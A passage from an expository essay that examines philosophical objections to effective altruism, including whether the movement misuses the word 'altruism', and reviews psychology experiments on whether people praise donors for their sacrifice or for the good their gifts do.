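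This is also a problem for anyone who devotes their life to doing the most good. Wolf argues that a utilitarian can't escape it by saying that well-rounded people make the world happier, because the happiness he could add by being more interesting company is tiny compared with what he could achieve by looking after the sick and the starving. He could take up a hobby such as gardening to keep himself going, but he would have to limit it and be ready to give it up. He would also value his roses as a contribution to the general happiness, rather than simply loving them for their beauty as another gardener might. Wolf says the utilitarian has "one thought too many", a phrase she takes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams.

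MacAskill's definition doesn't require anyone to live like this, and Rubenstein quotes Singer as saying that typical effective altruists leave themselves time and money to do what they want. Wolf's argument is a problem for them only if they have to justify each evening off as a way of doing more good later.

Other philosophers have questioned Wolf's picture of saints. Adams (1984), in *Saints*, observes that real saints are not bland. St Francis was eccentric, and saints have often given offence by being too truthful and tend to have an unusual capacity for joy. Carbonell (2009), in *What Moral Saints Look Like*, studies the physician Paul Farmer as an example and concludes that being a moral saint is not so bad. These replies do more to show that saints can be happy and interesting than to answer Wolf's point about the roses.

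Railton (1984) addresses that point more directly by asking whether people who aim at the best results must become estranged from what they love. He thinks a man can love his wife without calculating, as long as he would change how he lives if he found he could not defend it morally. Wolf had already doubted that anyone could be passionate about something while consciously holding it on that kind of condition. The husband in Railton's example seldom has to think about the condition, which makes him more believable than the utilitarian with the roses.

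### Williams and the chemist

Williams's own objection to utilitarianism concerned integrity, by which he meant the connection between people's actions and the convictions they live by. He made it in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a debate with the Australian utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. In his example, George, a newly qualified chemist with a family to support, can't find work. A colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research much more keenly.

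A utilitarian would tell George to take the weapons research job, since his family would have an income and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought this reasoning treated George's convictions as just one consideration among others, to be set aside whenever other people's plans meant that he could do more good by ignoring them. He argued that requiring this of George would cut him off from his own actions and so attack his integrity.

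Marshall (2025) argues that Williams's objection must be different from the complaint that morality asks for too much sacrifice, though people sometimes confuse the two. Williams's characters lose their integrity even when nobody asks them to give up their desires and relationships in general. George, for example, would be better paid. So the objection can apply even to the kind of altruism Kaufman recommended, with larger effects and less sacrifice. It might apply to a man who goes into banking to give his salary away, if he thinks banking is wrong. According to Lim, 80,000 Hours advises against taking a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the greater good. That advice would probably protect George's integrity, but not that of everyone whose convictions conflict with the option calculated to do the most good.

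Williams thought that integrity could be outweighed. In his other famous case, a man called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth. Williams thought that the utilitarian answer, to shoot, was probably right, but denied that it was obviously right. Someone could similarly think that Snowden had good reason to favour her library, but that the eyesight of 10,000 people was a better reason to give elsewhere.

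### Results for choosing, sacrifice for praising

Much of the case for sacrifice and motive is about how much credit people deserve. That suggests a compromise in which people choose gifts by their results but praise givers for their sacrifice and motives. Under this compromise, the care worker should send her money to the investor's more effective programme, and others should admire her more than him. Colvin can still say that the investor's results don't make him the better person.

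Snowden would gain little from this arrangement. She gave to the library because she loved it, so anyone who tells her that her devotion was admirable but her money should have gone abroad is rejecting her reason for giving.

A more practical difficulty is that praise changes what people do. Suppose the local paper adopts the compromise and stops writing about donors who gave nothing up for anyone else's sake. The restaurant owner keeps his $10,000 next year, and the 50 healthy years it would have provided are lost. Donors who want to be in the paper also have a reason to look for gifts that visibly require sacrifice, whether or not the gifts help anyone. The size of these effects depends partly on what people actually praise, which psychologists have studied in experiments.

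Smart thought people should judge praise by its effects. He would have put the restaurant owner on the front page if that brought in more good gifts. Williams replied that nobody could run such a system openly. Blame works partly because people wonder whether they deserve it, and it works less well once they realise that the speaker only wants to change their behaviour. This is probably less of a problem for praise, since charities go on sending warm letters of thanks even though donors can guess why. But Williams also thought that someone who believed Smart's theory would find it hard to blame himself, knowing what blame was for. If the care worker believed it too, she might find it equally hard to be proud of her gift.

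The paper could avoid some of these problems by thanking the restaurant owner for 50 healthy years without calling him selfless. That would be honest, though he might not think the thanks worth $10,000. It could also praise the care worker for caring about the people she helps, rather than for going without a car. Someone who cares about people wants to know whether they are better off, so a donor hoping for that kind of praise would have to find out what the money does.

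## The charge that effective altruism misuses the word "altruism"

Colvin expected Singer to talk about lower-case "effective altruism", meaning self-sacrifice, and was disappointed to hear about the capitalized "Effective Altruism" movement. Other critics have turned this kind of disappointment into a formal charge, the appropriation objection. They say the movement claims the word "altruism", and the credit that comes with it, for something that is not altruism.

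The charge is best stated using a term that the American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1908–1979) introduced in 1938. A "persuasive definition" changes what a familiar word describes but keeps its power to praise or condemn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains his main example. One man says that a mutual friend lacks culture, because the friend has had little schooling and speaks ungrammatically. Another answers that culture "in the true and full sense" means imaginative sensitivity and originality, which the friend has in abundance. Both men use "culture" as praise, but the second applies it to different qualities. Stevenson called such words "prizes" that each speaker tries to award to the qualities he prefers.

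Critics of effective altruism could argue in the same way. People admire altruists because the word makes them think of kidney donors, or of nurses who stay at work in an epidemic. The movement has attached the word to a project that requires no sacrifice. The investor can join by giving one per cent of his income to a good programme. Most people who hear him called an effective altruist have never read the definition, so he receives some of the admiration they feel for kidney donors. A woman who spends her evenings with a lonely neighbour, however, learns that her kindness is ineffective. Stevenson would have expected both effects, because he thought people more readily admire something when they learn to call it by a flattering name, and less readily when they learn not to. He also thought people could influence each other in this way without meaning to, so the charge doesn't require that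 anyone set out to deceive.

Some persuasive definitions are harmless because they are unlikely to fool anyone. Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, cites a remark attributed to Gandhi that defines victory as an outcome in which the defeated does not hate the victor. A character in an Aldous Huxley novel mocks a less innocent definition, the brewers' idea of "true temperance" as a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner. Aberdein thinks a redefinition is legitimate if the speaker makes clear what theory it comes from, justifies it, and keeps some core of the old meaning. The speaker should also have a reason for using the old word rather than inventing a new one.

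MacAskill is open with his readers that he is engineering a concept. But he also believes that many people outside the movement understand effective altruism quite differently from him, and Aberdein thought a redefinition could mislead only listeners who don't know the theory behind it. The same definition might therefore be fair in an academic book and misleading on a poster. MacAskill defends his choice of word less well, because he explains why his definition omits sacrifice but not why the thing he defines should be called altruism. The people who voted for the name in 2011 had no public movement in mind.

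Critics can be guilty of persuasive definition too. *Persuasive Definition*, by the French research laboratory ICAR, points out that the first man in Stevenson's example is also trying to influence his friend, though the traditional definition supports him. Colvin's "True altruism involves self-sacrifice" has the same form as the second man's claim about culture, and tradition supports her less clearly than it does the first man, because the sense of "altruism" that requires no sacrifice is the older one. So the objection has to be that effective altruists benefit when people hear the more demanding of two meanings, not that they changed a settled meaning.

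### Ioannidis on the sacrificed poor

Iraklis Ioannidis, a philosopher who teaches at a grammar school in England, makes the most elaborate version of the charge. In *Shackling the Poor, or Effective Altruism* (2020), he argues that effective altruism "is not authentic altruism" because it depends on sacrificing the very people it is supposed to save. He thought other critics had concentrated on the movement's results, and he wanted to examine its foundation, which he takes to be Singer's drowning child argument.

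Ioannidis first argues that calling one kind of altruism effective implies that there are other kinds, so the word "effective" must add conditions to altruism. He is right, but this doesn't by itself show that effective altruism isn't altruism. A careful driver meets conditions that other drivers don't, and is still a driver. He also remarks in a footnote that the movement's demands, such as earning as much as possible in order to give it away, have the same structure as Comte's "living for others". Comte invented the word "altruism", so this remark is hard to reconcile with the charge that effective altruists aren't altruists.

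Ioannidis next argues that giving money is not like pulling a child out of a pond. A donor faces a great many refugees rather than one child, and saving hundreds of drowning children might require a much larger sacrifice than muddy clothes. The passer-by also rescues the child himself, while a donor pays other people to act. Ioannidis compares this with punching someone and hiring someone else to do it, which are different events even though the victim may be hurt just as much.

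Ioannidis's punch example undermines his own argument. Most people would blame a man who paid for a punch about as much as if he had thrown it himself. If paying for harm can be a way of harming someone, it is hard to see why paying for help can't be a way of helping. Ioannidis wants the two cases to match in every respect, but Singer's argument requires only that the differences don't matter morally. The number of refugees does matter, but Singer already allows people to stop giving when giving more would mean sacrificing something comparably important.

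Ioannidis has a better point about what refugees can do for themselves. Unlike a drowning child, they can often say exactly what help they need, but a donor who thinks of them as drowning children may never ask. This is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't count against every gift. GiveDirectly sends people cash to spend as they like, and Ioannidis mentions it only to say that money still comes between the giver and the recipient.

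Ioannidis's argument about motive starts from Singer's claim that helping others can give meaning to lives that people find empty. He concludes that the giver's real purpose is a meaningful life, and that the poor are a means to it. If so, the giver needs other people to stay in need. Colvin had made the same accusation in 2013, writing that the movement's members "need global poverty to continue existing" to clear their consciences.

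Singer acknowledges that giving benefits the giver. In *What Is Effective Altruism?* he writes that if people flourish by doing the most they can for others, "that is the best possible outcome for everyone". He thinks their happiness does not make them less altruistic. This seems right in most cases. A nurse may find her work deeply meaningful without wanting anyone to be ill, and the work would hardly satisfy her if she didn't care whether her patients recovered. One could test a donor by asking how he would feel if poverty ended tomorrow because of a trade agreement he had nothing to do with. A donor who would be delighted cares about the poor, even if he would then have to find something else to do with his life, while one who would be sorry fits Ioannidis's description.

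Ioannidis has no evidence about how many effective altruists are like that, but his point does apply to how Singer recruits them. A reader who takes up giving purely to feel less empty is not yet an altruist by Batson's or Kraut's standards, though he may become one if he starts to care about the people he helps.

The last step is the one that gives the paper its title. Ioannidis objects that effective altruists measure poverty in money, take capitalism for granted, and aim to end only *extreme* poverty. He compares charity to throwing someone a life jacket and leaving them in the water. By giving in this way, he argues, donors do sacrifice something of comparable importance, namely the chance of freeing the poor from poverty altogether. He is turning Singer's own principle against him, and it is a clever move. (The poor haven't agreed to this sacrifice, so it is not the kind that Colvin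 admires.)

But this step works only if charity keeps people poor or replaces something that would free them. Ioannidis gives no evidence for either, and a donor can pay for bed nets and also campaign for land reform. MacAskill lists work by effective altruists on migration, voting systems and criminal justice. Even if Ioannidis were right about the effects of charity, a donor who sincerely but wrongly believed that the nets helped would still be acting for other people's sake. Ioannidis would have shown that the movement was ineffective, which is a serious charge, but not that its members weren't altruists.

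### Four complaints

Three sets of critics have used the pun "defective altruism", but not all in the same sense. One is Robert Hanna, a philosopher influenced by Kant. In Against Professional Philosophy's *Defective Altruism* (2022), he defines altruism as acting for reasons that are not self-interested, but he doesn't accuse effective altruists of being selfish. He worries most about a "paradox of effectiveness": the better the movement is at raising and spending money through global capitalism, the more it props up the system that causes the problems. He argues that doing a little towards a better system may be better "even from a maximizing point of view". Hanna is therefore judging the movement by its results, and his objection isn't to its use of the word "altruism".

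The complaints that do concern the name are that effective altruists give nothing up, that they have the wrong motive, that they have no personal relation to the people they help, and that they claim as their own something everybody wants. Whether each complaint succeeds depends on what "altruism" means:

| Complaint | Altruism as costly help | Altruism as concern for others | Altruism as any help |
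|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | Succeeds against members who lose nothing | Fails | Fails |
| Wrong motive | Irrelevant | Succeeds against members who don't care about the people they help | Irrelevant |
| No personal relation | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Claims what everyone wants | Concerns the word "effective" | Concerns the word "effective" | Concerns the word "effective" |

Colvin's complaint about cost has some force against the investor, who won't notice his loss, but none against the care worker, who can give to the same programme. MacAskill says many members make significant sacrifices to do more good. If so, the name may suit most of the people who use it, even though the definition would also include others whom the name doesn't suit.

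MacAskill's descriptions of effective altruism have changed on this point. Replying to Berger and Penna in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he wrote that it was, in general, about dedicating "a significant portion of your time or money" to helping others. His 2019 definition doesn't mention a portion. A critic could say that the movement became known under the stricter description and kept its name under a looser one, which is close to what Stevenson had in mind. MacAskill could answer that his reply described what members typically do, while his 2019 definition was of the project itself.

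Singer doesn't think good results are enough to make someone an effective altruist either. He imagines someone who sets up a factory in a poor country and pays wages that lift local workers out of extreme poverty. If the owner spends the profits on living as luxuriously as possible, Singer says, the owner is not an effective altruist, even though the workers benefit. An owner who built the factory to help people escape poverty would reinvest much of the profit to help more of them. Singer treats what people keep for themselves as evidence of what they care about, as Colvin did when judging his donors.

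### Conditional concern

A student made the complaint about motive in *Effective Altruism: Not Effective and Not Altruistic*, published in March 2022 in the Swarthmore Phoenix, Swarthmore College's student newspaper. The student accepts that altruism can be in the altruist's own interest, but thinks people are altruistic because their concern for others would outweigh their self-interest if the two conflicted. One example is a woman who eats less when food is rationed so that others can have more. People call her altruistic even though she doesn't insist that her food go to whoever would gain the most from it. Effective altruists do insist on something like that, so the student concludes that their concern is conditional and therefore isn't altruism.

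The example shows that altruists don't need to set this condition, not that people who set it aren't altruists. If the woman has one spare loaf and gives it to a neighbour who hasn't eaten for two days, rather than to one who missed lunch, she is no less altruistic for having compared them, because the comparison only affects whom she helps. A donor who kept his money whenever no charity met his target for lives saved per dollar would be different. His concern for others would stop above a certain price, and one could reasonably doubt that it was altruism. MacAskill's definition doesn't imply that he should keep the money, since the best available use of it may still be disappointing.

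The student also contrasts donors with someone who runs into a burning building to save a child without stopping to calculate. An effective altruist might instead leave the child, carry out a Picasso, and sell it to save many more children. The same reasoning applies to MacAskill's own example of the family of five and the $20,000 painting. The student quotes MacAskill's estimate, from his book *Doing Good Better*, that saving a life in the developing world costs about $3,400. At that price, $20,000 would save nearly six people, compared with the five in the family.

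MacAskill can reply that the painting belongs to a museum, so selling it would be theft. But most people would still be appalled if the rescuer owned the painting and left the family to die. They would be less likely to call him selfish, since he would be giving up a valuable painting for six strangers. If his choice is wrong, it is wrong for some reason other than a lack of altruism.

### Strangers and birthday presents

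The complaint about personal relations comes partly from Berger and Penna (2013), in *The Elitist Philanthropy of So-Called Effective Altruism*. According to a summary of their article, the movement's logic "can kill the very altruistic spirit it claims to foster". They were answering, among others, the writer Eric Friedman, who had compared thoughtless giving to picking a friend's birthday present at random in a mall. Berger and Penna replied that a consistent effective altruist would buy the friend nothing and search the world for the person most in need of a present.

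The joke works because giving a birthday present is an act of friendship. But few people think of it as charity, and Friedman's point was only that a good present takes some thought. None of the established senses of "altruism" requires the helper to know the person helped. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger is a standard example of an altruist, and their motive is clearer than usual because the stranger is unlikely to repay them.

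Berger and Penna seem to mean by "altruistic spirit" a donor's freedom to support whatever cause they love. Penna added in the comments that the choice of cause is a matter for the individual's conscience alone. MacAskill answered that people are entitled to that kind of privacy over choices that affect nobody else, such as whom they sleep with, but that a choice between charities affects who lives and who dies. This is a good reason to allow criticism of donors' choices, but not to deny that they are altruists. A woman who pays for an opera performance because she wants the audience to enjoy it is acting for their sake, even if the same money could have saved several lives.

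### Who owns effectiveness

The American essayist Freddie deBoer thinks the movement's name describes what every sincere giver already wants. In *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*, he writes that "do good well" is no more a philosophy than "be a good person" is a moral system. He argues that whatever is commendable about the movement isn't particular to it. Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) adds that the name is self-righteous because it implies that everyone else is ineffective or doesn't care.

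This complaint conflicts with Colvin's. She thinks effective altruists fall short of what "altruism" means, while deBoer thinks they are claiming a word that applies to everyone who tries to help. Both could be right only if the word has more than one meaning.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports the movement, replied to deBoer in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*. He guesses that fewer than a tenth of people give away a fixed and considered share of their income or take a job in charity, and that fewer than a tenth of those think hard about which charities matter most. He gives the example of a local group called the Coalition to End Homelessness. Although everyone wants to end homelessness, he says, nobody accuses the coalition of stealing the idea, because it runs shelters and most people don't.

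Better evidence than Alexander's guesses suggests he is right to separate wanting from doing. In *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, Stefan Schubert and Lucius Caviola observe that people sacrifice substantial resources for others but don't spend them effectively. The project may also be less obvious than it sounds. When Crooked Timber's *In defence of effective altruism* (2023) described the project as giving poor people what they most need, a reader objected that the aim is more specific. Someone who wants to do the most good per dollar will often have to pass over poor people in Australia for poorer people elsewhere, and plenty of sincere donors don't want to do that.

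Alexander's comparison is weaker as a defence of the name. "Coalition to End Homelessness" states a goal, while "effective altruist" describes a person and seems to imply that the person has succeeded. Yet MacAskill and Pummer also count people who genuinely try and fail as effective altruists. deBoer and Current Affairs therefore have a fair complaint about the word "effective", though deBoer is wrong that the movement has no distinctive content.

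### Other names

Alexander suggests "systematic altruism" as a clearer name, though he doubts that a movement of this size can rebrand. The new name would answer the objection from Current Affairs, because people can be systematic without being better than anyone else. It would not answer Colvin's, because her concern is the word "altruism", which the new name keeps.

"Effective giving" would do the reverse. It would suit the care worker and the investor, since nobody expects a giver to suffer and the investor gives $30,000 whether or not he notices it. But "giving" usually suggests money, so the name would poorly describe someone who took a lower salary to study malaria. MacAskill says one of the main misunderstandings of effective altruism is that it is entirely about donations. In a 2015 survey of members, 36% planned careers earning money to give away, 25% chose research and 13% chose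 non-profit work. The advisers at 80,000 Hours thought that only about 15% of altruistic graduates who could be happy in many careers should earn to give in the long term.

"Beneficence" means doing good to others. It covers research as well as donations and implies nothing about the helper's motive or whether helping involves a loss, so it fits MacAskill's definition better than "altruism" does. The restaurant owner's gift would count as beneficent whatever his motive. But most people never use the word, and it doesn't distinguish a gift that cures fifty people from one that cures five. Adding "effective" would make that distinction but would also bring back deBoer's complaint.

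In May 2022, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell coined a related word, "beneficentrism", for the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among a person's central life projects (Chappell 2022, *Beneficentrism*). He presents this view as what utilitarians get right, without their most controversial claims. A beneficentrist can believe that people have rights and that they needn't always do as much good as possible. Chappell thinks every sensible moral view should probably include beneficentrism.

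The word "beneficentrism" has one clear advantage over "effective altruism". The investor couldn't become a beneficentrist just by giving away one per cent of his income, because he would also have to make helping others a central part of his life. That would go some way towards satisfying Colvin. But beneficentrism includes a claim about how people should live, which MacAskill deliberately kept out of his definition of effective altruism, and "central" is vague. A person can also make helping others central to her life and still help badly, even though the investor can buy 300 healthy years with one per cent of his income.

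Chappell still uses the older name. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023), he defends effective altruism and describes its core ideas as "beneficentric". The two terms work well together, since "beneficentric" describes what a person values and "effective altruism" describes a project that someone with those values might take up.

### What a new name would not change

Part of this dispute is only about the word "altruism", and Kaufman's proposal to drop the word would settle that part. If the movement called itself "effective giving", Colvin would have no reason to say that its members claim to be altruists, and nobody would come to a talk expecting advice about bores. Whether the investor is "really" an altruist would be mainly a question of definition.

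Most of the critics would still object if the movement had a humbler name. Hanna would still think that the money sustains an unjust system. *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, an article in the journal Radical Philosophy, complains that the movement's ratings groups act as "king-makers" among animal charities, promoting those they deem effective while others lose funding. A humbler name for the groups would not help the charities that lose out. The philosopher Alice Crary (2024) does object to the movement's wording, but her complaint is that effective altruists use "reason" and "evidence" to mean a technical programme rather than the ordinary notions. She also worries that interventions which do well in trials can fail in real life, and a donor should want to know about that regardless of the terms used.

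A new name would do even less to answer the objection of the Swarthmore student, who is profoundly deaf. Many effective altruists compare programmes by counting years of life adjusted for health, which counts a year of a deaf person's life for less than a year of a hearing person's. If a rescuer could save either the student or a hearing but otherwise identical twin, the calculation would favour the twin. The student finds that repugnant. Defenders of such measures have to explain either why the calculation is right or why it shouldn't decide such cases.

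Colvin and Kaufman would still disagree about whom to admire. Stevenson distinguished disagreements in belief, which are about the facts, from disagreements in attitude, which are about what to favour. Colvin and Kaufman could accept every fact about the investor, including that he wanted to help, that his gift bought 300 healthy years and that he never missed the money. Colvin might still find nothing to admire in the gift, while Kaufman might hope that more people would do the same.

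## Experiments on whether people praise cost or benefit

Psychologists have studied what people praise by describing a helper, changing either what the helper gives up or what the help achieves, and asking for a rating. Samuel Johnson did this with gifts to charity in *Moral Reputation and the Psychology of Giving* (2019). He recruited 598 Americans online and excluded 65 who failed an attention check.

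Each of the other participants read about one donation. In one version, Julia gives $20, $200 or $2,000 to a health charity, and her gift cures blindness in either one or ten children in Ethiopia. Other versions were about hunger, education and disaster relief. Participants rated how praiseworthy the act was from 0 to 10, and the donor's character from "ordinary" to "saint-like".

Praise rose with the sum given but not detectably with the number of people helped. Giving ten times as much raised praise by an estimated 0.40 (margin of error 0.18 to 0.61), and helping ten times as many people raised it by an estimated 0.16 (−0.12 to 0.44). These margins overlap, so the study is only weak evidence that the sum matters more than the number helped. Johnson's regression coefficients, 0.40 and 0.08, make the difference look larger than it is. He coded the three sums as −1, 0 and 1 but the two numbers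 of people as −1 and 1, so the second coefficient is only half the gain from helping ten times as many.

Johnson's explanation of the result is that people praise donors when they see evidence of good character, because they want to know who will cooperate with them. Julia controls how much she gives, and other people can see the sum. The number of children cured depends partly on the charity and on luck, and outsiders seldom see it, so the sum is better evidence of her character. Philosophers who say that a sacrifice proves concern make much the same argument, but Johnson is describing how people judge, not how they should.

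If he is right, the sum should matter less when people already know that the donor is generous. Johnson tested this with another 600 people, 91 of whom he excluded. Participants read, for example, about Rob, a receptionist who earns about $31,000 and gives away roughly 30% of it every year. One of Rob's gifts is for disaster relief, and it is $12.50, $125 or $1,250, depending on the version. The effect of the sum on praise fell to 0.25, and its effect on ratings of character almost disappeared.

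The drop has another possible explanation. If Rob gives away about $9,300 every year, he gives up the same amount however much of it goes to disaster relief, and participants may have noticed that the larger gift was no larger a sacrifice. Johnson suggests that future studies could show a donor's generosity in some other way, such as volunteering, which would help separate the two explanations.

He also ran two follow-ups, one in which the people helped were Americans and one in which the donors gave time instead of money. Doubling his coefficients for the number helped, and assuming he coded the follow-ups in the same way, gives these gains in praise:

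| | Gift one step larger | More people helped |
|---|---|---|
| Money, for people abroad | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Money, for Americans | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Money, from a donor known to be generous | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Time | 0.09 | 0.34 |

According to the paper's subtitle, praise tracks "personal sacrifice rather than social good". The first two rows fit that claim, but the third shows no real difference and the last shows the opposite. Even in the first row, increasing the gift from $20 to $2,000 raised praise by less than one point out of ten. Participants knew nothing about Julia's income, so they couldn't tell whether $2,000 was a sacrifice for her.

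### The doctor in Rio

Erlandsson, Wingren and Andersson (2020), in *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*, tested a wider range of influences on how people see helpers. They wrote ten stories about helpers and gave six of them to 143 people in Sweden and all ten to 459 people in the United States. In each story they varied how much the helper did, usually by a factor of about five, and one other feature, such as the helper's feelings. Each participant saw only one version of each story they read.

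One story bears directly on the sacrifice view. A doctor volunteers in the poor areas of Rio de Janeiro and saves either five or forty lives a year. Outside work, she either enjoys a life of luxury or shares the hardships of the poor. The American participants rated her on a scale from −2 to 5:

| | Saves 5 lives a year | Saves 40 lives a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in luxury | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| Lives in hardship | 4.17 | 4.25 |

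One group of participants thought better of a doctor who lived in hardship and saved five people than of one who lived in luxury and saved forty. In the story, the first doctor's hardship had no stated benefit for her patients. But participants may have disliked the luxury, which looks callous in a slum, more than they admired the hardship. Swedish participants gave about the same rating to a doctor who lived in hardship and saved 11 people as to one who lived in comfort and saved 55.

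Feelings and motives mattered too. Americans rated a donor who was moved by the sight of need at 3.37, and one who felt little at 2.51. Giving $50 a month rather than $10 raised the rating by only 0.22. Americans also preferred a donor who acted from empathy over one who wanted to stop feeling distressed, and a soup-kitchen volunteer who wanted to help his community over one who also hoped to see a girl he liked. They even preferred a donor who had raised his monthly gift from $5 to $15 over one who had cut his from $60 to $50.

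Johnson and Erlandsson and colleagues found fairly similar effects, though their claims seem to conflict. Johnson emphasises that the sum given matters, while Erlandsson and colleagues emphasise that the amount of help hardly does, even though the help in most of their stories was a sum of money. In their American stories about ordinary donations, giving five times as much typically raised the rating by 3 to 6% of the length of the scale. Johnson's first study implies a rise of about 3% for the same increase. Both effects are small, and visible hardship had a larger effect than either.

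In another study, with 398 people in Sweden, the researchers tried to get people to give more weight to results. Before rating the helper, half the participants answered the question "How much good for the people in need does X by doing this?" This slightly raised the ratings of helpers in most of the stories, but by about the same amount whether they had done a little good or a lot.

### Warm and competent helpers

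People admire helpers for different things, and a single rating of praise can hide this. In *Effects of Cost and Benefit of Prosocial Behavior on Reputation*, Kawamura, Ohtsubo and Kusumi asked 274 people in Japan to rate helpers separately for warmth and competence. In one of the twelve situations, someone listens to a colleague who has failed at work, then gives the colleague advice. The listener spends either many hours or a few minutes helping, and the advice is either very helpful or beside the point.

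These are the average ratings across all twelve situations, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the two kinds of helper that matter most to the dispute:

| | High cost, little benefit | Low cost, large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 5.96 | 6.04 |
| Competence | 3.38 | 5.76 |
| Likeable as a friend | 4.62 | 5.57 |

People thought the two helpers were about equally warm, but they thought the effective one was far more competent and would rather have that person as a friend. This result supports Kaufman more than anything in Johnson's first study does.

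The comparison favours benefit, though, because the stories varied it more. Participants saw a difference of 3.6 points between the high and low benefits, but only about 0.75 between the high and low costs. Relative to those differences, cost raised warmth more than benefit did. Participants also read every version of each situation, which made the differences easy to spot. In two smaller studies, Kawamura and colleagues varied only cost or only benefit and found much the same pattern. They didn't ask whether the helpers were moral, so their results can't be compared directly with Johnson's.

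### Giving time and giving money

Colvin's example of self-sacrifice was a gift of time, while the donors she criticised gave money. Many people seem to share her preference. *Moral signaling through donations of money and time* (Johnson and Park, 2021) found that people consider gifts of time more praiseworthy than gifts of money, even when the two use up similar resources.

Johnson's slides on this research, *The Psychology of Ineffective Altruism*, give the example of Megan and Kate, who each earn about $70,000 a year. Megan volunteers for a week with a charity that takes people to Nepal to build houses. Kate gives $1,350, about a week's pay, to a charity that hires local carpenters to build them. People recognised that gifts like Kate's do more good, but they praised volunteers like Megan more. They thought volunteers cared more about the cause and had better characters.

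Johnson and Park trace this partly to a belief that time is closer to the self than money is, so giving it is a greater sacrifice. In Johnson's earlier follow-up, though, volunteers earned no detectable extra praise for giving more time, and he suggested that people might value money more than time. Neither explanation fits both results. People may notice whether someone gave time but pay little attention to how much.

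The preference for gifts of time over gifts of money depends on how the money is described. When Johnson and Park described a gift of money as a week's salary, this preference shrank and in some comparisons reversed.

### Donors who compare charities

In Johnson's first study, nothing suggests that Julia chose her charity because it would cure ten children rather than one. If she helped more children only by luck, even a strict believer in the outcome view has little reason to think better of her. A fairer test of how people see effective altruists would describe donors who look for the best results.

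*Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025) compared "deliberators", who think about cost-effectiveness, with "empathizers", who respond to the feelings of the people in need. Across seven studies, participants thought deliberators were less moral and less desirable as social partners. People also expected to be judged this way. When the researchers drew attention to reputation, participants became more likely to choose causes that aroused more empathy but did less good for the money.

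This reaction makes some sense when people are choosing friends. Someone who responds to suffering will probably help a friend with a broken leg, while someone who compares options might decide that the afternoon would do more good elsewhere. The Swarthmore student similarly worried about concern that comes with conditions. But a useful friend isn't always the person who does the most for strangers. Donors can also feel for people and still compare ways to help them, just as a parent may compare surgeons because they are frightened for a sick child.

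### Two charities side by side

People who see one gift at a time may overlook its results because they can't tell whether the results are good. Few people know how many lives $1,000 ought to save. Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, tested this idea with 94 Americans, who said how much they would give to imaginary charities. Some participants saw one charity and others saw two:

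| | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
| Administration, per $1,000 | $600 | $50 |
| Lives saved, per $1,000 | 5 | 2 |
| Average gift from people who saw one charity | $156 | $254 |
| Average gift from people who saw both | $310 | $102 |

People who saw only one of two charities gave more if it was the one with low administrative costs, but people who saw both gave three times as much to the one that saved more lives. The researchers call this *evaluability bias*, a tendency to give more weight to whatever is easier to judge. It is easy to see that $600 is a large part of $1,000, but hard to judge whether five lives is a lot without something to compare it with.

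In a further experiment, Caviola and colleagues gave people a point of comparison without showing them a second charity. They told some participants that a charity saved two lives, and others that it saved two out of every ten people at risk. The average gift was $287 in the first group and $224 in the second, presumably because two out of ten sounds like a poor result.

Low administrative costs still had some appeal when people compared charities directly. People who saw a charity that saved five lives alongside one that saved two gave the first $358 when it spent $50 on administration, but $241 when it spent $900. With environmental charities, the preference for the more effective one was too small to be statistically clear. All these gifts were hypothetical, so participants gave none of their own money.

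In *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025), Chan and Feldman repeated four studies that Baron and Szymanska had published in 2011. Their 1,403 American participants divided imaginary donations between pairs of charities. When one charity could save a life for $10,000 and the other for $12,500, participants gave the cheaper one 81% of the money on average. Giving it everything would have saved the most lives, though Chan and Feldman warn that a few inattentive answers could account for part of the shortfall.

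Participants still preferred some charities to others when they were equally effective. They gave about three-quarters of the money to the charity that spent less on advertising, even though both prevented five deaths per $1,000. They gave 61% to children in their own country rather than to equally needy children elsewhere. They also favoured a charity that kept its donors anonymous over one that published their names, the opposite of what Chan and Feldman had predicted. Perhaps people choose anonymity to show that they aren't giving to impress others, or perhaps a good reputation is easier to turn down when the gift is imaginary.

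Most of these comparisons were between charities with the same aim. Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018), in *Impediments to effective altruism*, found that results have much less influence when the aims differ. They told 404 people about Mary, who could give to a charity that feeds five African children for a month with each $100, or to one that gives a homeless person in her own community two hours of job training. When Mary felt a connection to local causes, participants tended to say she should pay for the training. But participants who judged which charity would do the greatest good leaned towards the one that fed the children.

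The participants had seen both sets of figures, so ignorance can't explain their answer. In another study, people considered choosing a charity about as much a matter of personal taste as choosing a restaurant, and much more so than choosing a medical treatment. Many people would apparently defend Snowden's gift to her library even after hearing about the eye surgery.

### Values, or what is easy to judge

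Most of the side-by-side experiments measure only where people would give, not whom they would praise. An exception is the last of five studies in *Dimensions of Altruism* (Johnson, 2018), an earlier version of Johnson's research. Participants directly compared an expensive but ineffective act with a cheap but effective one, and effectiveness did influence their judgments. According to Johnson and Park, people called the smaller, effective gift more praiseworthy. So Julia's ten cures may have earned her little extra praise because participants had no other donor to compare her with.

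But people also compared Megan and Kate directly, and they still preferred Megan, even though they recognised that gifts like Kate's do more good. Comparing gifts makes people notice results, but they still care about apparent devotion. The findings of both experiments can be right if people give more weight to results when the gifts are of the same kind than when one gift seems more personal.

Comparisons often reveal what people really value, because they give people more information. Someone who learns that another clinic cures ten times as many patients understands her own choice better. But a comparison also draws attention to whatever differs between the options, and participants may guess that the experimenter wants them to use the figures. People rarely meet donors in carefully matched pairs, so an experiment with one donor at a time is probably a better guide to how neighbours will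 react to a donor.

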